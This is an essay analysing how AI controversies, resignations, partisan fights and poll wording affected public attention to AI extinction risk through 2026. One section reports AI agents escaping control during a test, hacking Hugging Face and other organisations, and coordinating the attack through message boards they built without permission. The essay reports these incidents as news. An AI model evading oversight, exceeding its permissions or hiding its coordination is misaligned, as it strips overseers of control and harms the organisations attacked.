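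Johansson's complaint may even have helped new readers learn about the resignations. She and Leike had both given people reasons to distrust OpenAI's management, and journalists had just revealed that the company made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Someone writing about the voice could easily have mentioned the resignations as another reason for distrust. Readers would then have learned that safety researchers had left, but not necessarily why those researchers thought advanced AI could be dangerous.

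### Grok's two scandals

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 9 July, xAI launched a more powerful model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish at launch.

Researchers at competing companies then criticised xAI in public, which they rarely do. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that releasing Grok 4 without any documentation of safety testing was "reckless".

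The missing report is more relevant to existential risk than the antisemitic posts. In such reports, companies describe whether a model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or deceive the people testing it. Few people would normally care whether a company had published one, but a chatbot that praised Hitler gave them a reason to. In this sense the scandal publicised a safety concern, though one about testing and disclosure. But Barak and Marks worked for xAI's rivals, and they might have criticised the launch even if Grok had behaved well.

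Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" were unusually high in July 2025, the month of the Grok scandal. But they had jumped on 5 June, more than a month before the posts, and they dropped back just as suddenly on 2 August, according to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Comparing July with May would therefore wrongly attribute the increase to the scandal. One suggested explanation was a European Commission consultation that began on 6 June, but it doesn't explain the sudden drop. Public interest rarely starts and stops so sharply, so the cause may have been a change in how Google collected the data.

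In January 2026, Grok caused a second scandal when users had it turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The images were already harming identifiable people, so it would be unfair to dismiss the scandal as a distraction. Someone worried about extinction could argue that a company that fails to stop its chatbot from making such images won't control a far more capable system. But reporters didn't need that argument to explain what was wrong with the images.

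Studies of AI incidents in the news could eventually show which other stories such scandals displace. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and tracks each theme's share of the total. A surge in one theme lowers the other themes' shares even if they get as many articles as before, so a test for displacement would also need the number of articles on each theme.

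### Warnings without a scandal

The 22-word extinction statement of May 2023 called on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, and it accused no one. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

About two weeks later, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that a striking number of prominent people had now given such warnings. Nerlich also noted that existential risk from AI had become a major talking point by the end of May. In June, many newspapers reported that an adviser to the British prime minister had said AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

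The statement lacked a culprit, but it had other advantages. Some of the people warning about the technology were building it, the text was short enough to print in full, and the subject was already in the news after the open letter in March and Hinton's departure from Google. News coverage of generative AI tends to spike around breakthroughs and policy debates, according to research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), so the statement may have benefited from a spike that had already begun. Nerlich's article counts combine several years of coverage, so they can't show how much the statement added.

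In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70 percent agreed with the statement. This is weak evidence of how much publicity it had received, because the pollsters read people the text, so respondents could agree without having heard of it before.

"AI 2027" had worse timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published this scenario on 3 April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research and become much more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems wipe out humanity. President Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most of the world the day before publication, and on the day itself the main US stock index had its worst fall in almost five years.

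Eisensee and Strömberg's reasoning suggests that a scenario editors could cover in any week should have received little coverage in a busy one. It still attracted prominent coverage, though nobody knows how much more it would have had in a quieter week. The following month Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, which shows that a warning can reach an influential reader without reaching many people.

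Even this warning came with a personal story. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth a lot of money as a result. Some readers of the scenario may first have heard of him for standing up to OpenAI.

### When safety became the news

Warnings about extinction usually lack an event for reporters to cover, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents caused several. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked other organisations. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, independent researchers reported in late August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used message boards they built without permission to coordinate the Hugging Face attack.

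The largest surge in attention came only after a resignation. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused his last two employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of racing towards a technology that their own staff believed could kill everyone. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) reported that the post had more than 25 million views within three days. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, reprinted by the *Hindustan Times* from the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that his post and a colleague's soon had hundreds of millions of views combined. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views.

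The same article reports that views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI increased more than tenfold that week and set a record. This is the best single measure for any of these episodes, because people who open that page are looking for the subject rather than a company or a celebrity. If the record covers the page's whole history, neither the extinction statement nor the OpenAI board crisis drew as many readers to it. A book co-written by Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually does in a week.

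The 2023 statement had also been a major story, so Soares's claim that the message "never broke containment until now" is too strong. In 2026, more people seem to have looked for further information, and more seem to have heard about the subject from friends, family or a pastor.

The warning also did well against other large stories, though the evidence here is one programme's choice on one day. On 11 September, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) listed the topics of a Fox News Radio programme about the media. Coxon came first, ahead of Vance's appearance at the Republican midterm convention and Trump's proposal to give every American adult $5,000.

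The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of about 3,800 words calling on the industry to slow down. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Altman and Musk, who had faced each other in court that spring, both supported his call, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

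Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) complained that NBC's breakfast programme opened on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" That evening, AI was the "consensus top story" on the main television networks, according to Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026). Both pieces are by conservative media critics who thought the coverage was hysterical, so they had a motive to quote the most alarming lines. They could less easily mislead readers about which story came first, since anyone can check a recording.

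Some of the coverage soon turned back into a dispute between famous people. On 15 September, ABC's evening news began with Trump rejecting the warnings as a "hoax". Viewers still heard, within a story about the president and his opponents, that a researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The dispute gave the networks a new reason to cover the warning a week after Coxon's post, but it also encouraged viewers to judge the danger by their opinion of Trump.

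The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the opposite complaint, also a familiar one, that warnings of catastrophe displace attention to present harms. He argued that AI was already causing harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse, Science and Culture Today reported. He may be right about some newsrooms that month, but no published count compares coverage of present harms before and after Coxon's post. In this case the warnings could also have drawn attention to present harms, because the Hugging Face attack was a real security breach as well as a possible sign of worse to come.

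### Why did this resignation get so much attention?

Coxon's post was both a warning and an insider's accusation against two famous companies, though it is sometimes treated as proof that a warning can succeed without a controversy. Leike's posts of May 2024 are a better comparison. Both men were safety-minded researchers who resigned and said publicly that their company was going too fast, but Leike's departure didn't lead the country's news for a week or set a lasting record for the Wikipedia article.

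There are several possible explanations. Coxon spoke openly about extinction, while Leike wrote mostly about priorities and resources. Coxon appeared on CNN the day he announced his resignation, and within a week the head of the company he had left largely agreed with him. Perhaps most importantly, AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests that summer, so his claim that companies couldn't control their systems no longer sounded hypothetical. With only two resignations to compare, nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

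*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risks of AI, came out in March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had expected it to have a bigger impact, and that friends and family started calling him in September to ask about the risks. The film had not changed, so something else must have prompted the calls. But the calls are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they came just before the film's release on Netflix.

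The hacking alone doesn't seem to have been enough either. The Hugging Face attack was public in July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned, but Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) credited his post with setting off the coverage. More likely, both the attack and the resignation were needed, because the attack gave people a reason to believe Coxon, who offered a simple account of what it meant.

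### When does a dispute carry a safety concern?

Coverage of a dispute seems most likely to mention a safety concern when reporters can't explain the dispute without it. Reporters had to mention the danger of AI to explain why OpenAI's board might put its mission ahead of the company's survival, but not to explain why an actress objected to an imitation of her voice. Grok's antisemitic posts were in between, because the obvious question was how xAI tested its products, which brought up the missing safety report but not the risk of extinction.

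The Musk trial shows that a dispute's formal connection to AI risk isn't enough to draw public attention to that risk. OpenAI's duty to humanity was central to Musk's complaint, but by the end a reader could follow the whole dispute as an argument about money, honesty and who had filed what and when.

This rule fits the episodes partly because it comes from them. A fair test would require predicting which new disputes will bring a safety concern into the news, then counting the articles that mention it. Even a correct prediction would not show whether readers remembered the concern or took it seriously. After the board crisis, some readers may have remembered mainly that people who worried about AI had almost destroyed a successful company.

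### Why these cases can't give a rate

The table can't reliably show what share of controversies carry safety concerns, because its episodes are famous, and whatever made them famous may also have affected whether they carried a concern.

Suppose an AI controversy coincided with a safety story 40 times. In 30 cases the controversy displaced the safety story, and in the other 10 it brought the safety story to a wider audience. Years later, someone compiles a list of these episodes from memory and old headlines. She finds 9 of the 10 safety stories that reached a wider audience but only 3 of the 30 that were displaced, because hardly anyone heard of those. The safety story reached a wider audience in 75 percent of the 12 episodes on her list, but in only 25 percent of all 40.

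The list may also contain far too many cases of displacement if a campaigner compiles it. If she spent months preparing a report and a celebrity scandal broke on the day it was published, she will remember that day for years.

The episodes in the table are also not independent. Altman was at the centre of three of the controversies, and Musk was at the centre of another two as well as the trial. Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, testified about his truthfulness in 2026. If reporters mentioned safety during the trial because they remembered the board crisis, the two episodes are not fully separate evidence.

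A study of how often controversies crowd out safety news would start with the safety stories, because a list of famous controversies leaves out the warnings that nobody noticed. Researchers could choose a type of event scheduled months ahead, such as summits or scientific reports, and record every one over several years. They could then compare coverage of the events that coincided with a big AI controversy with coverage of those that didn't. There may not yet have been enough such events for a precise estimate.

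## What happens when the warning itself becomes a partisan or reputational dispute?

The OpenAI board crisis and Musk's lawsuit were disputes about a company. Other disputes are about the people who warn of extinction, or about which political side the warning belongs to. If people lose trust in those who give the warnings, concern should fall among anyone who had relied on them. If people come to see the warning as one party's cause, concern should rise in that party and fall in the other, so the national average may hardly change.

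### Scandals about the people who warn

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. He had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and regards AI as one of the greatest dangers. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people to take the danger from AI seriously, apologised for a 1990s email in which he had used a racist slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

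Most people can't assess the technical arguments about whether an AI system could escape human control, so they have to decide whom to trust. A fraudulent donor or a racist email is a reason to trust someone less, even though neither scandal had any bearing on that question.

A scandal like FTX can lower public concern about AI only if people hear about it, connect it with AI and change their minds. Suppose half of Americans heard about FTX, a tenth of those knew that Bankman-Fried had paid for work on AI risk, and a fifth of those became less concerned as a result. That would be 1 percent of the public, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. These fractions are guesses, but the share who knew about the AI funding was probably small, because most reports on FTX were about customers' missing money.

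The available polling is consistent with the scandals having only a small effect on public concern, but it doesn't prove this. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. So the scandals hadn't made the idea too disreputable for ordinary people to worry about. Concern might still have been higher without them, and ChatGPT's success that winter could have hidden a decline.

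The damage was greater among people who already knew the field. FTX's charitable fund had promised grants that it could no longer pay, and critics could now criticize where the field's money came from. Weiss-Blatt, writing for Freethink, names Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as the biggest funders of effective altruism and the related rationalist movement. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. These are reasonable questions, and reporters could also ask them of people who call the danger overblown. One of those people, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown.

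### Climategate

The closest parallel comes from climate science. In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone released more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating data, and the press called the affair "Climategate". Several inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud, though some criticised their reluctance to share data.

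Survey researchers in the United States found that the affair reduced trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. These groups already had a reason to dislike the scientists' conclusions, which seemed to call for more regulation.

If scandals work this way, the FTX and Bostrom affairs came at a fortunate time for people who warn about AI. American politics had already divided over the climate by 2009, so many people wanted to believe the worst about the East Anglia emails. In 2023, however, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. A similar scandal now might do more damage, especially if it cast doubt on the evidence itself, as those emails did. It might suggest, for example, that researchers had staged an alarming experiment.

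### Do companies warn of doom for their own benefit?

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to get regulations that suit them. They call this *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it.

Suppose a new law requires every developer of advanced AI to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless, because they would cost smaller competitors far more relative to their size.

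The capture theory is that Amodei and Altman want regulation because it would make them richer. In September 2026 President Trump made the opposite accusation, that they are bad businessmen because it would ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Whether regulation would enrich or ruin them depends on its details. A law that applied only to the most powerful systems would fall mainly on the companies now asking for one, while a slowdown that stopped every company where it stood could preserve the leaders' advantage.

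A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to exaggerate, though the motive makes it weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious. She believes a company would warn about it with probability 0.8 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it weren't, since warning helps the company either way. After hearing the company's warning, she should raise her estimate to about 13 percent (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.54)). If an independent scientist would give the same warning with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious and 0.1 if it weren't, his warning alone should raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 36 percent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.09)). She learns much less from the company's warning, but it would be a mistake to lower her estimate because of it.

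The capture theory doesn't explain many of the warnings. Hawking had no AI company to protect in 2014, and Kokotajlo expected his refusal to keep quiet about OpenAI to cost him a lot of money. A critic can say that donors such as Moskovitz paid for some of the other warnings, but that is a separate accusation that needs its own evidence.

Distrust of AI companies can strengthen the case for regulating them. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wants strict regulation that the industry doesn't write, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

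### Trump calls the warnings a hoax

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". This was six days after Coxon announced his resignation and two days after Amodei's essay. He likened the idea to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and what he calls the "Global Warming Scam". He also accused Democrats of spreading fear about AI and described concern about data centres as part of the same campaign, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

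The comparisons were the main reason the issue became partisan. A Republican who had never thought about AI risk already had an opinion about the Russia investigation, and Trump was telling him that AI risk was more of the same. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes this as rewriting a complex debate in the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement.

Some of Trump's allies had already been attacking the motives of people who warn about AI. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu reports that the week before the posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming election and the growing threat from open-source AI. These accusations are both reputational and partisan, because they portray the people giving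 the warnings as dishonest and as secretly working for the other side.

The word "hoax" can mean that there is no danger, that somebody deliberately invented it, or only that people exaggerate it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, chose the mildest reading, telling reporters that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Coxon had said there was "a strong chance that we could all die" if development continued at its current rate, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Both could be right, because people could survive the decade even if Coxon's estimate of the risk was correct. Trump himself told a technology conference on the day of the posts that the country had to be "a little bit careful", which suggests that he saw some danger.

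The dispute doesn't follow party lines neatly. The day after the posts, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", but he also said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The organisers could hardly have arranged the event overnight, so the alliance was older than the posts. Sanders's main complaint was that a handful of very rich people were making the decisions, which a right-wing populist can agree with. But the two men's supporters might not agree on what the government should do.

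### Which party worries more?

Two polls from 2026 seem to show Republicans losing their fear of AI within months. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March, 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters and 61 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, conducted with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of independents.

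Fox's report gives no figure for Democrats, but if Republicans were 45 percent of the voters it polled, everyone else would have averaged about 47 percent ((52 − 0.45 × 58) ÷ 0.55). So Republicans were probably ahead in March and clearly behind in October.

Both results could be true of the same people on the same day. If 58 of 100 Republicans and 47 of 100 Democrats were very concerned about AI taking control, 24 of those Republicans and 40 of those Democrats could still think extinction is a high risk. The order of the parties would switch between the two questions without anyone changing their mind. A person can fear that machines will run his life without expecting them to kill him, and he can be very concerned about something he thinks is unlikely. The polls also sampled different groups, since Fox interviewed only registered voters.

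In a third poll, published by March, YouGov asked Americans about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. At about the same time, though, Republicans seemed more worried than Democrats about AI taking control. The YouGov question didn't mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

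Even on a single question, the size of the partisan gap depends on which answers the analyst groups together. Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for *Politico* how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. On both the right and the left, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including people who saw a "significant" risk raises the totals to 34 percent on the right and 43 percent on the left, and adding those who saw a "moderate" risk raises them to 61 and 72 percent. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, concluded that both sides "have the same fear", but a liberal outlet could have reported an 11-point gap from the same answers.

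Averaging many concerns together can also hide differences. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern, but conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. If they were slightly more worried about something else, the two differences would tend to cancel out in the total.

Better evidence comes from polls that repeat the same question. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

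| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 37 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 52 |

Republicans went from being 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023 to 7 points less concerned in 2026, as concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 points among Democrats. The national figure was 52 percent in both years, so the average does not show this shift. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

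Pew's question is about daily life, however, and a person could answer it while thinking of customer service. The closest thing to a repeated question about extinction is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. These groups are ideological, but ideology and party overlap heavily, so Democrats have probably become more worried about extinction than Republicans.

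The YouGov figures also show that the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction grew almost entirely because liberals became more worried. Their concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' fell by one, which could easily be chance. Conservatives seem to have become more comfortable with AI in daily life while remaining about as worried that it could cause extinction.

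### Did Trump cause the split?

Trump's posts can't have caused the reversal in Pew's figures, because Pew carried out its latest survey in June, three months before he posted them. The gap between the parties had already closed in 2025.

Trump may still have contributed in other ways. He returned to office in 2025, revoked Biden's executive order on AI and presented the industry as an American success. People who know little about a technology may adopt the opinion of a politician they trust, or oppose the opinion of one they dislike. That would fit Pew's finding that the most liberal and the most conservative people moved furthest. But Democrats had other reasons to worry. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed. Fear of unemployment could have made Democrats more negative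 about AI in general.

Perez and Dutta (2025) found that in Britain, too, people's views on the benefits and disadvantages of AI applications were linked to their position on the left–right scale. So some of the American split might have appeared under any president, not only Trump.

The polls after 14 September don't show what effect the posts had. The October result of 24 percent for Republicans is low, but without an August result for the same question, nobody can tell whether it had fallen. Researchers could test the effect better by showing a random half of Republican respondents Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, showing the other half an unrelated Trump post, and then asking both halves about extinction. This would measure the immediate effect of reading the claim, but not the effect of hearing it from friends and on television for months.

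### Does a partisan fight help or hurt?

Some people who worry about AI might welcome a fight with the president. Trump's posts helped keep the risk of extinction in the television news, and attacks on the other side spread unusually well on social media. A party that expects to gain votes from an issue will also keep raising it after journalists have lost interest.

The usual objection to a partisan warning is that the issue would lose half of its potential supporters, as climate change did in the United States. Republicans who had worried about AI might come to see that worry as a Democratic position. The dispute could also draw attention away from AI, because an argument about whether Trump is a liar leaves little time for one about how to control an AI system.

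So far there is limited evidence of such a loss. In the *Politico* poll, conducted from the day before the posts to the day after, 44 percent of people on the right wanted to pause AI development and 40 percent wanted it to continue. On the left, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent didn't. The gap is large, but even on the right more people disagreed with the president than agreed with him. In October, most Republicans and most Democrats told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. It is easier to agree on that goal than on a policy that would slow down American companies, and the parties agreed less about whether AI was developing too fast, which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans believed.

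Many voters do not yet seem to have connected their opinion about AI with their party. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. Trump may have made this connection harder for his own supporters by linking extinction to data centres, since around 60 percent of Americans want limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties.

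Whether a partisan fight is worthwhile depends partly on how many votes a law needs. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 US senators to get past a filibuster. Suppose 40 percent of each party's senators would vote for a law on AI safety, which gives it 40 votes. A partisan fight raises support to 90 percent in one party and lowers it to 10 percent in the other. If each party has 50 seats, the law now has 50 votes, which is still too few. The party in favour would need 63 seats to pass it (0.9 × 63 + 0.1 × 37 = 60.4), and neither party has held that many since the 1960s. Without the fight, support would have to grow from 40 to 60 percent in both parties, which may never happen if voters aren't paying attention.

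In a state legislature that needs only a simple majority, the same fight could help the law pass. Suppose the party in favour holds 60 percent of the seats. If 90 percent of its members and 10 percent of the other members end up supporting the law, total support rises from 40 percent to 58 percent (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40).

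## Why do most people worry about AI while few put it first?

Most voters in one poll could fear that AI will escape human control, while few in another want Congress to make AI a priority. Both polls could be right, because the first measures concern and the second measures salience, or how much priority voters give the issue. Concern and salience moved differently in the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections.

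In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025, according to Reuters. The share who see AI as a priority rose much more. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 7 percent of people put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October.

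### How far each measure moved

The rise in salience is too large to be chance. With about 1,000 people in each survey, random error would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points at these levels, and AI gained 14. The pollsters have progressive advisers, and they recruited their December respondents from an opt-in online panel. The panel may not be typical of voters, but that doesn't easily explain why the figure tripled.

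Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) describes the December survey, in which people chose several issues from a list of 22 and AI tied with vaccines and censorship near the bottom. The percentages for all 22 add up to about 457, so the average issue got about 21 percent. If the October list was similar, AI rose from one of the least popular choices to an average one, about level with crime and taxes.

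Because people could choose only five issues, AI may have gained by replacing others. It must have replaced less popular issues, or been added by people who had previously chosen fewer than five, because the top issues lost little or nothing. Between December and October, inflation rose from 57 to 61 percent, jobs stayed at 44 and healthcare slipped from 42 to 41.

Wlezien found that some of these rises happen only because other issues have become less pressing. That is unlikely to explain AI's rise, because voters had many other worries that year. Annual inflation was 3.7 percent in September, and the United States had been in a conflict with Iran since February, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*.

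The unchanged figure for concern is harder to interpret. The Reuters/Ipsos poll could detect a change of opinion, because opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49 to 57 percent over the same period. But a question about whether AI *could* threaten humankind doesn't measure how likely people think this is. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent in 2025 and at 20 percent in 2026 could have agreed both times. Some of the rise in salience may therefore come from people who were already worried and became more worried.

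Worry did increase modestly in a poll that asked people how worried they were, though over a different period. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier.

AI can also become a higher priority for the public while people grow friendlier to it. Between September and October 2026, the share of people with an unfavourable view of AI fell from 51 to 45 percent and the share with a favourable view rose from 42 to 46 percent, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Over the same period, the share who called AI a priority rose by 5 points. Some of these people may have wanted the government to help American companies stay ahead of China.

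### What people have to give up to choose AI

Polls that ask about AI on its own make it look like a decisive issue because respondents can call it urgent without ranking it against other issues. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

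A Quinnipiac University poll found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI, as WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports. The poll's analyst described the alternative as a candidate who was more "go, go, go". But candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, so a voter can sincerely prefer the cautious candidate on AI and still vote for the other because she cares more about another issue.

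Two AP-NORC polls from October 2026 show how much the format of a question affects the answers. In one, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the other, only about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, according to AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About 8 in 10 gave that priority to lowering the cost of living, and about 7 in 10 to ending the war.

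In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters rated 16 issues one at a time. Forty-four percent called AI "very important" to their vote, which put it eleventh, just below gun policy and just above the size of the federal government. The economy came first with 84 percent. Pew also asked voters to name an issue themselves in an open question. The economy came first again, and government ethics came second with only 9 percent, according to UA.News, so AI can't have had more than 9 percent.

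| What people had to do | Result for AI | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Say how urgent AI regulation is | 77% extremely or very urgent | Fox News |
| Say whether AI could threaten humankind's future | 62% yes | Reuters |
| Rate AI's importance to their vote, along with 15 other issues | 44% very important | Pew Research Center |
| Say whether AI laws should be among Congress's highest priorities | About 40% yes | AP |
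| Choose five issues from a list | 21% chose AI | Navigator Research |
| Name an issue without a list | 9% at most | UA.News |

The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the gaps between rows are only approximate. None of the six figures is a definitive measure of public interest. The last two rows are most useful to a candidate choosing the subject of her only television advertisement, while the first two are more useful to an official who wants to know whether voters would object to a new safety rule.

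### When is a risk "high"?

Poll wording can also make concern seem to rise or fall when opinions may have stayed the same. In September 2026, 63 percent of Americans told *Politico*'s pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In October, 33 percent told ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. The second figure covers only those who saw a high risk, so the difference doesn't show that fear of extinction halved within a month.

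The two polls' totals differ mostly because the *Politico* total includes people who called the risk "moderate". In that poll, 27 percent of people on the right and 29 percent on the left chose it. If the rest of the public was similar, removing that answer lowers the total from 63 to about 35 percent, close to the later poll's 33. The two polls probably found similar opinions, though their questions also differed in other ways.

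"Moderate" and "high" also mean different things to different people. Suppose two neighbours both put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5 percent. One is a nurse who would never give a patient a drug with a 5 percent chance of killing him, so she calls the risk high. The other bets on horses and calls it low. A pollster would put them in opposite groups although they agree about the odds.

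A poll can also combine extinction with more familiar dangers in a single answer. In October, Navigator Research asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI, and 44 percent chose its effect on "safety and security". That option included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried only about scams could have chosen it, so the survey can't show what share of the 44 percent were afraid for humanity.

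### Rankings and searches in 2025

People outside the United States also worry about AI without putting it first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. Yet in various polls, including this one, around 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The ranking predates AI's rise in the American polls of 2026, so it may be out of date, at least for the United States.

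The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 extinction statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

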